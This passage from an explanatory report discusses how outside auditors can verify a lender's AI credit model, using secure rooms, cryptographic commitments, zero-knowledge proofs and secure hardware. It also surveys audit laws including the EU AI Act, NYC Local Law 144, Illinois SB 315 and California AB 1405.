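The auditor can inspect the most sensitive material in a secure room, on a computer without a network connection, and take away only agreed results. This protects the model, but the lender controls the computer. The auditor should therefore bring test applications that the lender hasn't seen, record the hash of the model file, and compare some results with the letters applicants received.

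### Proving which model ran

Cryptography can link the model in the secure room to later decisions without revealing its weights.

1. The lender publishes a commitment to the weights, a number that hides them but that no other set of weights will match.
2. The auditor inspects the weights and confirms that they match the commitment.
3. For each later decision, the lender computes a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced this score from these inputs.
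4. The auditor or the applicant checks the proof without seeing the weights.

The proof would expose a lender that switched models after the audit. It doesn't show that the inputs were true or that the model is fair. According to Godinot and colleagues, researchers have also developed proofs that a decision tree was trained fairly, and proofs of a model's fairness on the data it receives in use.

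Godinot and colleagues still cautioned in August 2026 that these proofs may take a lot of computation and that the firm has to cooperate. The amount of computation depends on the model and the method. As an illustration, we can assume that a proof takes a million times as much work as the decision itself. A scoring model with 300 trees makes about 2,400 comparisons per application, so the proof would need 2.4 billion operations, or a few seconds on an ordinary processor. A language model with 500 billion weights needs about a trillion operations per token, so proving one token would take about 17 minutes on a chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second. The lender might be able to produce proofs for its scoring model but not for its agent.

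An alternative is secure hardware, where a special chip runs the model and signs a statement identifying the software it ran. Godinot and colleagues point out that everyone then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### What audit laws let an auditor see

The AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems include logging, under Article 12, and technical documentation, under other articles. These duties should give an auditor material to inspect, but the logging duty does not require anyone to hire an outside auditor. Verma and colleagues list incomplete documentation and poor logging among the main obstacles to audits, so the quality of the records will matter as much as whether they exist.

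New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since before the AI Act. Local Law 144 requires employers to commission an independent audit every year, publish it and tell candidates that they use such software, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. This audit requires data on outcomes by group, which an auditor can get without the model's weights.

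Compliance with New York City's Local Law 144 has been hard to establish. The State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the Comptroller's team found 17 potential violations and the city's department found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. The city couldn't tell from an employer's website whether a missing audit meant that the employer had broken the law or that it didn't use a tool the law covers.

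In July 2026, Illinois passed SB 315, the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above 500 million dollars. The auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law. The developer may insist on review at its own premises and restrict copying and note-taking, but it may not make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

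The law doesn't say whether "reasonably necessary" includes weights, so developers and auditors may disagree. The public gets a summary and a redacted report, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. The audit covers how the developer handles catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons. The lender could learn something from it about its agent's developer, but not whether the agent treats applicants fairly.

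California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, regulates AI auditors. The state must set up a public registry by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out covered audits (CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the text and earlier versions). A California Assembly analysis of the 2025 draft defined covered audits as those required by another state law, so the registry doesn't itself oblige a company to open its records. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final one bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that she sees the framework as a first step towards a system with more required audits.

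The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it gives an outside auditor no legal right to see anything.

None of these American measures would give an auditor access to the lender's credit decisions. Unless a financial regulator or a court orders more, the auditor has only the access that the contract grants. The contract should let the auditor draw the sample, contact applicants directly and keep the daily hashes of the log.
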